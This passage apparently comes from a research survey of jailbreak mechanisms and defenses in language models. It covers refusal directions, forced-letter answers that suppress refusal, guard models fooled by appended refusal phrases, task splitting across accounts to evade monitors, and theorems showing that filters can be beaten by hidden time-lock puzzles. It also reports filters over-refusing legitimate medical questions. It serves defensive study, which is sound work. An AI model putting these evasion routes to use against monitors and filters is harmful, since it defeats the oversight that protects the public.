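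The probes were right at least 70% of the time in every model, and more than 80% in three of them, when tested on attack methods included in their training data. The researchers then left one method out of the training data and tested the probes on it, repeating this for each of the ten most successful methods. Average accuracy fell to between 41% and 64% in four of the models, compared with 50% for guessing. It was higher only in Ministral, which had no explicit safety training, at 74% to 79%.

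Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks exploit different features of the prompt, but they accept that universal features might exist in a form their probes couldn't detect. A probe could also fail simply because it learned the typical wording of the attacks it was trained on. It could then miss a mechanism shared by attacks with different wording.

Ball's team found that subtracting the vector for one type of jailbreak often stopped other types, a more unified result than the probe finding. The two are compatible. Attacks may be hard to detect with one classifier yet fairly easy to stop with one intervention, because a strong intervention can restore refusal whatever had weakened it, whereas a probe has to detect the particular traces an attack leaves.

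Kirch's team also used their probes to guide changes to the activations. Without changes, the models complied with an average of 21% of 100 plain harmful requests. Changes guided by a nonlinear probe raised this to 41% or cut it to 4.8%, depending on their direction, while changes guided by a linear probe raised it to 27.8% or cut it to 15.2%. The features therefore affect compliance, and a single direction doesn't capture them fully. Because these requests contained no jailbreaks, the experiment can't show how many of the 35 methods depend on the same features.

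### Answers that leave no room for refusal

A model may also comply because the required answer format gives refusal little chance to develop. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* using WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B the questions both in open form and with four options and an instruction to reply with a single letter.

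The models almost never refused to choose a letter, even on questions they usually refused in open form. They also answered those questions correctly about as often as the other questions. The team used the tuned lens, which estimates what a model would output if it stopped at a given layer. In Llama, the correct letter became likely between layers 15 and 18, and a refusal never developed. On open questions that Llama refused, the refusal built up gradually from about layer 11.

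Activity along Llama's refusal direction showed the same contrast. The direction's cosine with the activations was about 0.11 to 0.12 for open questions that the model usually refused, but less than 0.04 for the same questions in multiple-choice form, close to the roughly 0.03 for harmless questions. This resembles the effect of an adversarial suffix, but the cause seems to be the instruction to answer with a letter rather than any disguise of the subject. When the options were listed without that instruction, the model had about a 50% chance of beginning with a typical refusal word. Adding the instruction reduced the chance to about 5%.

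To test the cause, the team ablated ten attention heads in Llama that promoted the answer letters. The chance of a refusal rose from under 1% to about 5%, while ablating random heads changed almost nothing. The ten heads compete with refusal, but they explain only a small part of the effect, because the refusal rate stayed far below its level without the instruction. In Qwen, ablating the corresponding heads didn't bring refusal back.

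A single letter also helps a user much less than a written explanation. The study is better evidence that the form of an answer can prevent refusal than that this route leads to seriously harmful output.

### Dormant features that support refusal

The largest count comes from Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*. They used sparse autoencoders to look for features whose removal would turn a refusal into compliance, and tested 861 harmful requests on each of two models. Across all requests, they found 110 critical features in Llama-3.1-8B and 2,538 in Gemma 2 2B. Removing the features chosen for each request jailbroke Llama 70% of the time and Gemma 33%. Removing the same number of random active features never worked on Llama and worked five times on Gemma.

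Many of the critical features, 77 in Llama and 1,656 in Gemma, were inactive on the requests for which the search had selected them. Leaving them out of the ablation cut successful jailbreaks from about 600 to 372 in Llama and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma. Prakash and colleagues explain that these features lie dormant until the active ones are ablated, then switch on and help keep the model refusing. They call the dormant features redundant, but degenerate would be more accurate.

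This supports the dormant-backup explanation of self-repair but doesn't settle the dispute. Sparse autoencoders set weak signals to exactly zero, so a feature that appears dormant may already have been slightly active. It's also unclear what these features do. In Llama, most of those that switched on did so at the marker that begins every text, and about 31% had descriptions mentioning punctuation or programming. Strengthening the dormant features made Gemma call meditation harmful and then refuse to discuss it, while Llama only produced odd sentences containing the word "no".

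The 2,538 features that Prakash's team found are parts of refusal, not separate routes past it. One jailbreak might suppress hundreds at once. The number also depends on the autoencoder, because two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points may share only about 30% of their features. It matters more for defenders that existing models already have some backup for refusal, although it evidently doesn't stop many jailbreaks.

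### A minimum for prompt attacks

Prompt attacks require at least two different repairs. One improves the model's recognition of harm that an attack hides, and the other strengthens the connection between recognition and refusal when the harm is visible. CodeAttack interferes with both recognition and its connection to refusal, so it might require both repairs.

Prefilling and forced letters may belong to a third group, in which the pressure to continue or to answer in a certain form overrides refusal. They could also be two more cases in which the model detects harm but doesn't refuse. Testing a repair for role-play on these attacks would help distinguish between the two explanations.

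There is no good upper limit on the number of routes. Kirch's results make it unlikely that one simple feature explains all 35 attack methods, but they don't show that there are 35 mechanisms, or even ten. Routes that begin differently can also meet later. For example, many attacks weaken the refusal direction, and *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) argues that models share one mechanism for writing different types of harmful answers. A defender might therefore need several repairs at the start of the routes but only one near the end.

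### Three ways to change the weights

Changes to the weights give a cleaner comparison, because researchers can start from the same model and make it unsafe in different ways. *Behind Harmful Compliance* (Kabir and Tiganj, 2026) compares three such changes in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B: supervised fine-tuning on harmful answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded harmful answers, and an edit that removed the refusal direction. All three brought the models close to 5 on a harmfulness scale of 1 to 5.

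The models then behaved quite differently in other tests. "Reflection" in the table means adding an instruction to consider safety standards before answering.

| Test | Reinforcement learning | Removal of the refusal direction | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, Qwen (83.8% before) | 83.7% | 84.7% | 74.6% |
| School mathematics, Llama (76.9% before) | 77.5% | 77.0% | 2.4% |
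| Judging whether requests are harmful | About as good as before | Worse in Qwen, little changed in Llama | Much worse in both |
| Harmfulness with reflection, Qwen | 5.0 → 1.0 | Moderate fall | 4.8 → 4.1 |
| Harmfulness with reflection, Llama | 5.0 → 2.7 | Larger fall than in Qwen | 4.9 → 2.5 |
| Restoring the refusal direction | Partial repair | Strong repair | Almost no effect |

After reinforcement learning, the models still rated harmful requests as violations that a safe assistant should refuse, then complied with them when asked directly. Their internal representations also stayed close to the original model's. This is another case where models recognize harmful requests but don't refuse them, which explains why a reminder about safety could work so well on Qwen.

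Kabir and Tiganj say that the fine-tuned models barely responded to the same reminder, but this is true only of Qwen, whose score fell by 0.7 points. The fine-tuned Llama model's score fell by 2.4 points, slightly more than the 2.3 points for the version trained by reinforcement learning. The response to the reminder therefore distinguishes the two kinds of training only in Qwen. The fine-tuned Llama model had lost nearly all its ability in mathematics, so some of the drop in its score might come from worse answers rather than renewed caution.

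The three methods weren't equally successful on every test. On a second collection of harmful requests, Llama complied 46% of the time after fine-tuning, 77.6% after removal of the refusal direction, and 80.7% after reinforcement learning. Qwen's rates were closer, between 67.3% and 74.4%. Models with similar scores on one test can therefore differ in how harmful they are, as well as in how they became harmful.

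The repair experiment is the best evidence for different mechanisms. We would expect restoring the refusal direction to work after an edit that removed it. Its failure after fine-tuning is more informative, because it means losing this direction can't be the whole problem. Kabir and Tiganj describe the damage from fine-tuning as spread across the model and hard to repair at any one point.

Zhao and colleagues found that harmful fine-tuning had little effect on a model's internal representation of harm, which seems to conflict with the poor judgments of Kabir and Tiganj's fine-tuned models. But Zhao's team measured activations, while Kabir and Tiganj asked the models for ratings, and a badly damaged model might still represent harm but be unable to report it. Kabir and Tiganj also had to train longer to make fine-tuning as effective as reinforcement learning, and they didn't match the learning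 rates or the number of updates, so some of the extra damage may come from the amount of training or other training settings.

Training on different harmful examples can lead to much the same mechanism. Kabir and Tiganj also ran reinforcement learning separately on six categories of harm, including deception, privacy violations and violence. Most of the resulting models became harmful across all 16 test categories, with an average score of about 4.6, and their internal representations resembled one another more than they resembled the original model's. The main exception was the model trained on privacy violations.

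Weight changes can cause at least two kinds of damage that need different repairs. They can remove the refusal direction or, in supervised fine-tuning, change the model more broadly. Reinforcement learning seems to cause a third kind, because restoring the refusal direction helped only partly even though much of it remained after training. The evidence for this third kind is weaker because it comes from two models of similar size, with one training run for each method.

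These minimums could be too low for larger models. Wollschläger's team found that larger Qwen models supported refusal cones of higher dimension, perhaps because their longer activation vectors leave more room for distinct directions. If the number of mechanisms also grows with model size, a developer who counted the repairs needed for an 8-billion-parameter model would underestimate the number needed for a much larger one.

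## Whether harmful outcomes are easier to recognise than the routes to them

Nobody knows how many routes lead to unsafe compliance. An outcome-level defense avoids that uncertainty, but only if harmful outcomes are fewer or easier to recognise than the routes to them.

If each distinct text counts as a separate outcome, outcomes are not fewer than the routes to them. A ten-sentence answer with two possible wordings for each sentence has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions, and most sentences can be worded in far more than two ways. The case for targeting outcomes therefore depends on recognising what all those versions have in common.

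Some earlier results suggest that harmful outcomes are easier to recognise than the routes to them. Kirch and colleagues' probes mostly failed on unfamiliar kinds of attack, whereas the probe that Cunningham's team trained to detect harmful exchanges missed very few bounty attacks. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different models and attacks and were predicting different things.

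### Degeneracy outside the model

The main objection is that degeneracy extends beyond the model's output. A harmful text is one of many that could convey the same information, and using that information is one of many ways to cause the same harm.

Suppose a family is planning a surprise party for Maya at one of eight local restaurants and tells its shared AI assistant not to reveal which one. Maya suspects something is happening on Saturday and wants to know where. The family could block particular tricks, such as Maya pretending to be her father, but she could think of others. An output filter that blocked the restaurant's name would stop many tricks at once, but a riddle or a description of the building would get past it. A filter that understood meaning would catch those too.

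Maya could still ask which restaurants are open late on Saturday, which can seat 30 people and which let guests bring their own cake. If each answer rules out half of the remaining restaurants, three answers narrow eight candidates to one, and none of them mentions a party. Her probability of naming the right restaurant rises from 1/8 to 1, so the leakage on Glukhov and colleagues' measure is 1 × log(8), or about 2.08, the same as if the assistant had told her directly.

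The family could have the assistant keep track of everything Maya might work out, but then it would also refuse to help her book an ordinary dinner. A friend might also give the secret away without the assistant's help. Moving the party would work however Maya found out, provided the family noticed in time and could get another table.

There are many ways to reach the outcome at every level. A defender has to find a level where one test catches most harmful cases without stopping too many innocent ones.

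### Filters that mistake a refusal for safety

A guard model is a language model trained to judge whether a request or an answer is harmful. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) found that a polite refusal attached to a harmful answer can mislead many guard models.

Developers often build training data for guard models by having a safety-trained model write the harmless answers and an unrestricted model write the harmful ones, so nearly all the refusals are among the harmless answers. WildGuardMix, a widely used collection, contains 10,651 refusals of harmful requests, all labelled "unharmful". A guard model trained on such data could learn to treat refusal wording as a sign of safety, whatever else the answer contains.

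The team tested nine guard models from six families on 282 harmful answers. They added one of three refusal phrases to each answer and left the rest unchanged. As a control, they instead added one of three unrelated sentences, such as a fact about Paris. The table covers the five guards whose training data is public. All percentages are shares of the 282 answers. The last two columns count answers that the guard originally caught but passed after at least one of the three additions.

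| Guard model | Caught at first (%) | Passed after a refusal phrase (%) | Passed after a control sentence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 67.4 | 37.7 | 0.7 |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 74.1 | 21.7 | 5.0 |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 75.5 | 16.0 | 5.7 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 71.3 | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Nemotron Content Safety 4B | 64.9 | 4.9 | 3.6 |

With a refusal phrase added, WildGuard missed more than half of the harmful answers it would otherwise have caught. The two Nemotron models were trained on more varied safe answers, including warnings and offers of other help, and refusal phrases affected them hardly more than the control sentences did. That fits the explanation about training data, although the models differ in other ways too. Guards with undisclosed training data also had the weakness. Llama Guard 3 1B caught only 48.7% of a second collection of answers without a refusal phrase,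 and adding one at the end made it miss another 39.1% of the collection.

Models do produce answers that combine a refusal with harmful content. In He and colleagues' AutoDAN example, the model began by refusing and then complied.

Feng's team repaired much of the damage without retraining the guards. In seven of them, the team found the attention heads and neurons behind the mistake, at most 8.6% of the total, and switched them off. The share of answers that got past the guards because of a refusal phrase fell from 16.4% to 3.4% on average, and the guards judged ordinary answers about as well as before. The repair also worked when the phrase appeared in places that the team hadn't used to find the components.

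Checking the output therefore doesn't remove the problem of internal mechanisms, because the filter is also a model and an attacker can look for routes past it. Even with nothing added, the nine guards missed between 19% and 38% of the harmful answers. They are open models with at most 8 billion parameters, so the best commercial filters may miss fewer.

### The same request for good and bad reasons

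False alarms, the opposite error, are hardest to avoid when the same information has both good and bad uses. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists can't make without growing the pathogen they want to protect against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on the toxic parts of snake venom.

At first, Claude Fable 5's filters blocked almost all biology questions. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on standard medical tests. Fable 5 refused 17.4% of the questions in MedQA, which resemble those in the US medical licensing exam, and 20% of those in PubMedQA, which are about research abstracts. It refused 99.4% of the cases in RareBench, where the task is to diagnose a rare disease from a list of symptoms. Two older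 Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5 refused at most 0.4% of the questions in any test.

The refusals had little to do with difficulty, since all three other models correctly answered 215 of the 258 MedQA questions that Fable 5 refused or got wrong. The wording of the RareBench prompt wasn't the main cause either. When the team used a more neutral prompt, Fable 5 still refused 90.7% of the cases it had refused before.

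Most of these blocks probably came before the model had written anything. In a test of specialist medical knowledge, 87% of the refusals contained no text, while the rest contained clinical reasoning that the system then blocked. The results are therefore mainly evidence about how hard it is to judge requests, and a filter that read the answer before deciding might have made fewer mistakes.

In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology classifier to describe harmless uses in more detail, then retrained it. Biology questions then triggered the classifier about 85% less often. Many of the false alarms were therefore avoidable, although the announcement doesn't include how many harmful requests the new version misses. The classifier still blocks professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design, where good and bad uses may differ only in the user's intent.

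*RefusalBench* (2026) includes 15 biology prompts that any model ought to refuse. They differ from its legitimate dual-use prompts chiefly in lacking a defensive, diagnostic or therapeutic purpose, which an attacker can easily make up. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) found that refusals tend to depend on a request's wording rather than its biology, so a model may refuse routine work that contains alarming words and miss a hazard hidden in a protein structure file. Agents that could reason about the biology sometimes found threats that simpler filters had missed.

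Harmful outcomes may be easier to recognise when they have a fixed form. *BioFirewall* (2026) screens genome-editing plans, which must specify the location of the edit, what it inserts and the type of cell. It refused none of 288 legitimate plans, so its false-alarm rate on plans of this kind is below about 1% with 95% confidence. However, the plans came from templates, so the test doesn't show how the system would handle requests in ordinary language. The false-alarm rate also doesn't measure how many dangerous plans the system would catch.

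### Harm spread over harmless answers

An attacker can split a harmful task into questions that are each acceptable and combine the answers elsewhere, so even a filter that judged every answer correctly would block none of them.

In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) measured how much attackers gain by splitting a harmful question into parts. They wrote 50 multiple-choice biology questions that safety-trained models usually refused and that weaker, unrestricted models couldn't answer. A weak model then divided each question, put the parts to a stronger model and combined the replies. GPT-5 answered 1.3% of the questions correctly when asked directly, 18.7% under the best of four conventional jailbreaks, and 50.6% when the questions were split. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which refused far fewer of the questions, was more vulnerable to conventional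 jailbreaks, so splitting is most useful against models that refuse well.

The parts were also hard to detect. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Llama Guard 3 8B scored 0.71 on ordinary jailbreaks but only 0.60 on split questions. Keeping up to 30 of each user's most suspicious messages and judging them together raised a larger model's score from 0.71 to 0.86. Attackers could still cause many false alarms by hiding their requests among a large number of harmless ones. *Magnet* (2026) similarly looks at the capabilities a user accumulates over many sessions.

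A single user's history doesn't help if the attacker has many accounts. In a 2025 campaign against about thirty organisations, attackers divided their work with Claude into small tasks that looked defensive, and Anthropic identified the misuse by connecting evidence from separate sessions. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built a monitor that does this automatically (*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, 2026). It groups similar requests from different accounts, and when a group becomes suspicious enough, a language model examines the requests together.

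The team hid simulated attacks, based on cybersecurity exercises, in ordinary traffic. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught 65.8% of the attacks and interrupted 1.47% of the harmless conversations. The best ordinary monitor caught 55% at the same rate of false alarms. When the ratio was ten to one, the new monitor caught between 81% and 87%.

This is a useful improvement, but at that rate a service with a million harmless conversations a day would wrongly interrupt about 14,700 of them. Anthropic's final classifier refused about 0.05% of ordinary traffic, although it screened different traffic for different things. The new monitor also helped against ordinary jailbreaks, because people who search for them tend to try similar versions from several accounts.

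### Accounts that nobody can connect

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines a harder case, in which the attacker's requests come from accounts that the service cannot link. Suppose three accounts each ask for a different piece of ordinary programming help. They may belong to three strangers, or to one person who will combine the pieces into something harmful. The service receives the same requests either way, so no monitor that relies only on those requests can distinguish the two cases, however capable it is.

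The service can still stop the attack by refusing one of the pieces to everybody. Suppose that 10 innocent users want the first piece, 20 want the second and 30 want the third. Refusing the first is cheapest, at a cost of 10 innocent requests. If the attacker tries only once and the service can't tell the attacker's requests from the others, the lowest attack success rate it can achieve is

attack success = 1 − B/D

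where B is the average number of innocent requests it is willing to refuse and D is the number it would have to refuse to stop the attack for certain. With D = 10 and B = 2, the attack works 80% of the time. Attackers who can try again do better.

Sun's team tested this with 91 harmful programming tasks that models refused as a whole but answered in parts. They also collected 11,393 innocent requests for the same parts. They allowed a defense to refuse at most 1% of those and 0.5% of unrelated requests. None of the ten policies they tested stopped the attacks within these limits. On unfamiliar kinds of task, with many innocent requests for the same parts, attackers succeeded at least 99% of the time on the first attempt and always by the second.

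The result depends on how many innocent people want the same help. With only one innocent request for each of the attacker's, the best defense within the limits held attackers to a success rate of about 40% on the first attempt, but that rose to 84% by the fifth. The researchers constructed this traffic themselves, and nobody outside the companies knows how often attackers and innocent people ask for the same help in practice.

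Sun and colleagues conclude that a service needs evidence from outside the conversation, such as verified identities, or some way to make new accounts costly. Either would make the service less private and harder for legitimate users to reach.

### The cost to privacy

A company has to keep requests to compare them over time. Many businesses had arranged for AI developers to analyse their prompts and then discard them, known as zero data retention. Anthropic didn't offer Fable 5 on those terms. Its reason, according to Jetstream Security's *AI Advisory*, was that some misuse becomes visible only in patterns across many requests.

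Customers with confidential material objected. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI announced a system for monitoring safety without keeping customers' prompts and outputs, and that Anthropic announced its own alternative soon afterwards. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes an arrangement, introduced gradually from autumn 2026, that lets customers keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that alerts go to the customer and that nobody at Anthropic reads them.

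This protects confidential data but relies on each customer to investigate its own alerts. Connecting the parts of an attack spread over several organisations could also become harder, and retention was supposed to reveal that kind of misuse.

### Removing the knowledge

A developer could avoid much of this monitoring if the model contained no dangerous information. This matters more as models improve, because *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% of its benchmark performance on average when jailbroken, compared with 33.1% for the weaker Haiku 4.5.

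One method is to leave dangerous material out of the training text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents related to biological threats. They removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of keywords, which was about 8% of the main training text. For the last phase of training, they also tried a more precise filter, which used a small classifier to restore flagged documents that seemed harmless. This roughly halved the number removed. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

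The team tested the models on biology questions that serve as a safe substitute for dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer got 46% of the original multiple-choice questions right, so the team removed the questions that other models could guess from the options alone. They also tested the models without showing the options, and the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models showed no clear loss of general knowledge or reasoning.

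The filtered models also withstood later tampering. After 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, they still showed much less knowledge than the unfiltered model. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

The main alternative to filtering is unlearning, in which a developer trains a finished model to suppress particular knowledge. This costs much less than training a new model. O'Brien's team compared filtering with circuit breakers, which worked about as well before any tampering but failed quickly under further training, even on ordinary Wikipedia text. Unlearning seems to leave much of the knowledge in the weights, where further training can recover it, whereas an attacker has to teach a filtered model that knowledge from scratch.

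Filtering does not stop a model from using information supplied in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 further questions and put a passage containing the answer in the prompt. The filtered models could then answer well, because filtering had removed their knowledge of the facts but not their reading comprehension. Circuit breakers prevented this, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied the passage. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right passage may not need the model much. But a capable model could still help if the hard part is applying the information.

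Filtering also requires someone to recognise which documents are dangerous. But mistakes matter less than they do in a conversation, because removing a harmless document doesn't turn a user away. The developer can also take days to decide. A company that keeps its weights private could give trusted users a separate database of the missing material. Filtering is less useful against harms that need no special knowledge. For example, a model that can write a friendly message can also write a threatening one, and filtering out documents wouldn't remove that ability without damaging the model's ability to write friendly messages.

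### Acting later to cover more

Supporters of outcome-level defenses can accept that degeneracy recurs at every level and still argue that each defense placed a step closer to the harm covers routes that earlier defenses miss, as the table shows.

| Where the defense acts | What it can cover | When it acts | Innocent cases it has to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal mechanism | Attacks that depend on that mechanism | Before or during the answer | Harmless requests that affect the same mechanism |
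| Output text | Any attack that makes this model write recognisably harmful text | As the model writes | People with a good use for the same text |
| Information gained | Also harmful tasks split into harmless parts | After some of the answers | Everyone who wants one of the parts |
| Harm in the world | Also help from other models, books or people | When someone uses the information | Everyone who does something similar for a good reason |

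This is a good reason to add later defenses, but a weaker reason to rely on them. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) defines a harm window, which opens when an AI agent first commits to anything harmful and closes when it carries out the whole plan. A monitor has to act within that window. If an attacker splits the task well, the first convincing evidence may appear only near the end, after the model has given most of the help.

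How long a defender can wait before acting depends on whether the harm can be reversed. A bank that discovers a fraudulent payment may be able to reverse it, so it can wait for good evidence and inconvenience few customers. Nobody can recall a pathogen after its release, so for harms like that a developer has to act while the evidence is still ambiguous and accept more false alarms, as Anthropic did when it blocked nearly all biology questions.

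Better evidence about the user can reduce those false alarms. Anthropic now has a verification programme that gives life scientists models with less restrictive biology safeguards. It relies on who is asking, which a filter can't reliably work out from the request or the answer.

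## Whether any defense can be complete

People make three claims about how well a defense works. The weakest is that it stopped every attack in a test. A stronger claim is that it stops all attacks of a stated kind, such as any prompt under 1,000 words. The strongest is that it stops all attacks, including any change to the weights.

Tests can establish only that attacks like the ones tried rarely succeed. If 300 attacks chosen at random all fail, the success rate for attacks of that sort is below about 1% with 95% confidence. But real attackers study the defense and look for exceptions. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) adapted attacks to 12 published defenses and got past all of them, most more than 90% of the time, although attacks had rarely succeeded in most of the original evaluations, with rates near zero. Even a defense that survives such a search may have a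 weakness that nobody has found. To show that no attack of a given kind works, a developer has to prove it or check every attack of that kind.

No defense of a useful model can be complete against every attacker, because anyone with the weights can train the model on whatever they like. The serious dispute is therefore about whether a defense can be complete against a stated set of attackers, such as people who can only send prompts.

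### When one bypass is enough

The argument against relying on a single mechanism has three premises:

1. A defense prevents unsafe compliance only by protecting one mechanism, M.
2. At least one route leads to unsafe compliance without depending on M.
3. Some attacker in the stated set can use that route.

It follows that the defense is incomplete for those attackers. The argument is valid, so a defender who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Degeneracy makes the second premise plausible but doesn't guarantee it. In the funnel network, A and B can replace each other, but both act through C. If M is C, every route passes through the protected mechanism and the argument fails.

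Attackers who can retrain the model can bypass a defense that targets the refusal direction. Kabir and Tiganj found that restoring this direction did almost nothing after harmful fine-tuning. The evidence on prompt attacks is less clear. Yu and colleagues made four kinds of attack much less successful by resetting the direction, so many of those attacks probably work through it, but the defense would be complete only if all of them did.

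An experiment could hold M in its refusing state while attackers search for prompts that work anyway. Finding none would be good evidence but not proof, because someone else might search better. Proof has to come from how the system is built. For example, users of a hosted model receive only the text the developer's server sends, so every harmful answer has to pass an output filter on that server. This guarantee still depends on correct software, as the fault in Anthropic's first bounty programme showed.

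A complete defense has to check every route and recognise every harmful case. A mechanism-level defense may leave some routes unchecked. An output filter covers every route to the user but may misclassify the text. The last layer is always a bottleneck inside the model, but harmful and harmless answers both pass through it, so the developer still has to tell them apart.

### Behaviour that training makes rare

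Safety training usually makes harmful behaviour unlikely without removing it. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that under certain assumptions, some prompt can always bring such behaviour back. They treat a model as a mixture of two components, one badly behaved and one well behaved:

P = α × P(bad) + (1 − α) × P(good)

Here α is the bad component's share before the model reads a prompt. Each sentence that the bad component would be more likely to write shifts the mixture towards that component, much as evidence shifts a belief. If β is the least that such a sentence shifts it on average, measured as the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, then there is a prompt of

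length = (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4) / β

sentences that makes the model behave almost as badly as the bad component, with ε setting how close it gets. Suppose that β is 5 and ε is 0.1. If α is one in a million, about 3.5 sentences are enough. If better training reduces α to one in a billion, the attacker needs about 4.9. Making the behaviour a thousand times rarer costs the attacker less than a sentence and a half.

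Wolf's team estimated that β was between 5 and 20 for Llama models, and that α was between about one in ten trillion and one in 66 million. About three sentences were enough to change Llama 2 13B's behaviour, roughly as the theory predicted. The tests covered traits such as agreeableness, not dangerous technical help. Nobody can extract the components from a real model, so the team used a model fine-tuned to behave badly as a substitute for the bad component.

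The theorem applies only if the model has a bad component that stays bad after any prompt and whose text remains distinguishable from the good component's. A small chance of harmful text, which practically every language model has, isn't enough. It's uncertain whether a model's ability to give dangerous help forms such a component.

This result mainly concerns mechanisms. It holds for any number of refusal mechanisms, as long as they leave a bad component of this kind in the model. It also covers one simple outcome-level defense, generating n answers and returning the safest. The attacker then needs a prompt only log(n)/β sentences longer, or about 0.9 sentences for 100 answers when β is 5. The result doesn't cover a filter that can reject every answer.

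Developers could still limit the length of prompts, since the attacker needs enough text to shift the mixture. Standing safety instructions increase the length required, and the model's own well-behaved replies in a conversation also make the mixture harder to shift. However, Wolf and colleagues also found that β was about five times higher in the safety-trained Llama model than in the version without that training. They conjecture that safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but easier to bring out.

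The theorem would not apply to a behaviour that had been removed completely. Filtering the training data comes closest to complete removal, but the models O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt.

### Judging text by its meaning

Output filters face different limits. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) begins with programs, which models often write. Rice's theorem shows that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. So no filter can correctly classify every possible program as harmful or harmless.

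The theorem assumes unlimited memory, so it doesn't strictly apply to real computers, as Glukhov's team acknowledges. It also doesn't rule out a filter that blocks every program it can't verify. Such a filter could avoid passing anything harmful but would reject many useful programs.

Their other proof covers text of limited length. Suppose a model can produce only four outputs, A, B, C and D, and only D is forbidden. A user could have told the model to swap D with any one of the others, so A, B or C might stand for D. Without information about which swap, if any, the user chose, a filter must block all four outputs to be certain of stopping D.

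The proof assumes that the model can carry out any reversible transformation, that the user can reverse it, and that a disguised text is as harmful as the original. Glukhov and colleagues accept that models make mistakes with complicated transformations but point out that tools for running code could remove this obstacle.

In practice, the amount of information in an answer also limits what it can hide. A ten-word sentence can't contain a ten-page manual unless the user's key supplies nearly everything, and then the user hardly needs the model. A filter that reads the whole conversation may also recognise the instruction to disguise the answer. Glukhov's team reply that running a complicated instruction may be the only way to learn what it does.

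These results apply to outcome defenses that judge output text. A developer could get a much stronger guarantee by letting the system return only answers from an approved list. If the list contained 500 harmless answers, no user could receive a harmful one. But the system would be far less useful, and each answer could still carry about nine bits of hidden information. Users could also combine several permitted answers into something harmful. Glukhov and colleagues therefore recommend treating misuse as a security problem and also controlling who has access and monitoring what they do.

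### Messages a filter has no time to read

A filter is usually much smaller than the model it protects, because running a second large model on every request would be expensive. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that this difference can be fatal. Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve. The best-known version asks for

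r^(2^t) mod n

where n is the product of two secret prime numbers and "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. Without the primes, the only known way to solve it quickly enough to matter is to square r repeatedly, t times in a row, and extra computers don't help.

For example, let r = 2, t = 5 and n = 33. Squaring r five times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 33 each time, gives 4, 16, 25, 31 and finally 4, which is the answer. Someone who knows that 33 = 3 × 11 can instead divide the exponent, 2⁵ = 32, by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20 and use the remainder, 12, as the new exponent. Dividing 2¹² by 33 also leaves a remainder of 4. The shortcut saves little here, but t can be in the billions, and it then takes only a few thousand steps.

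Ball's team show that there could be a model that finds such a puzzle hidden in an innocent-looking prompt, solves it and obeys the harmful request locked inside. A filter that runs much faster than the model can't solve the puzzle in time, so it can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one. If the model shares a secret key with the attacker, or has a public key that attackers can use, even much more powerful filters fail.

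By a further theorem, for any model there could be another whose harmful answers no efficient filter can distinguish from the first model's harmless ones, even if the filter uses more computing than the model. In the proof, whether an answer counts as harmful depends on solving a puzzle hidden in it. The researchers have in mind cases where the harm appears only when someone acts on the answer.

The theorems therefore apply to outcomes as well as inputs. They show that no method of building such filters can work for every possible model, but the proofs rely on models built to help attackers, so they don't establish that filters must fail on any model now in use. Such models would be a more realistic worry if an attacker had helped to train them.

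They also assume that the filter can't see inside the model, so they don't cover a probe that reads activations, like the one in Anthropic's later classifiers. Ball, Gluch and colleagues conclude that safety has to be part of the model itself. Wolf's theorem suggests nearly the opposite, because it shows that training the model may not be enough. Neither result rules out that combining training with a filter could work well.

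### The mathematical results of late 2026

The theorems about filters hold only if certain cryptographic problems are hard, and AI systems made several discoveries about hard problems in late 2026. In October, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the claim that every method for solving 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for n variables, where c is some constant above zero. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a certain kind of logical formula.

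Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on a blog by two computer scientists, gives the new algorithm's running time. Apart from a smaller factor, it is

2^(O(n × log log n / √log n))

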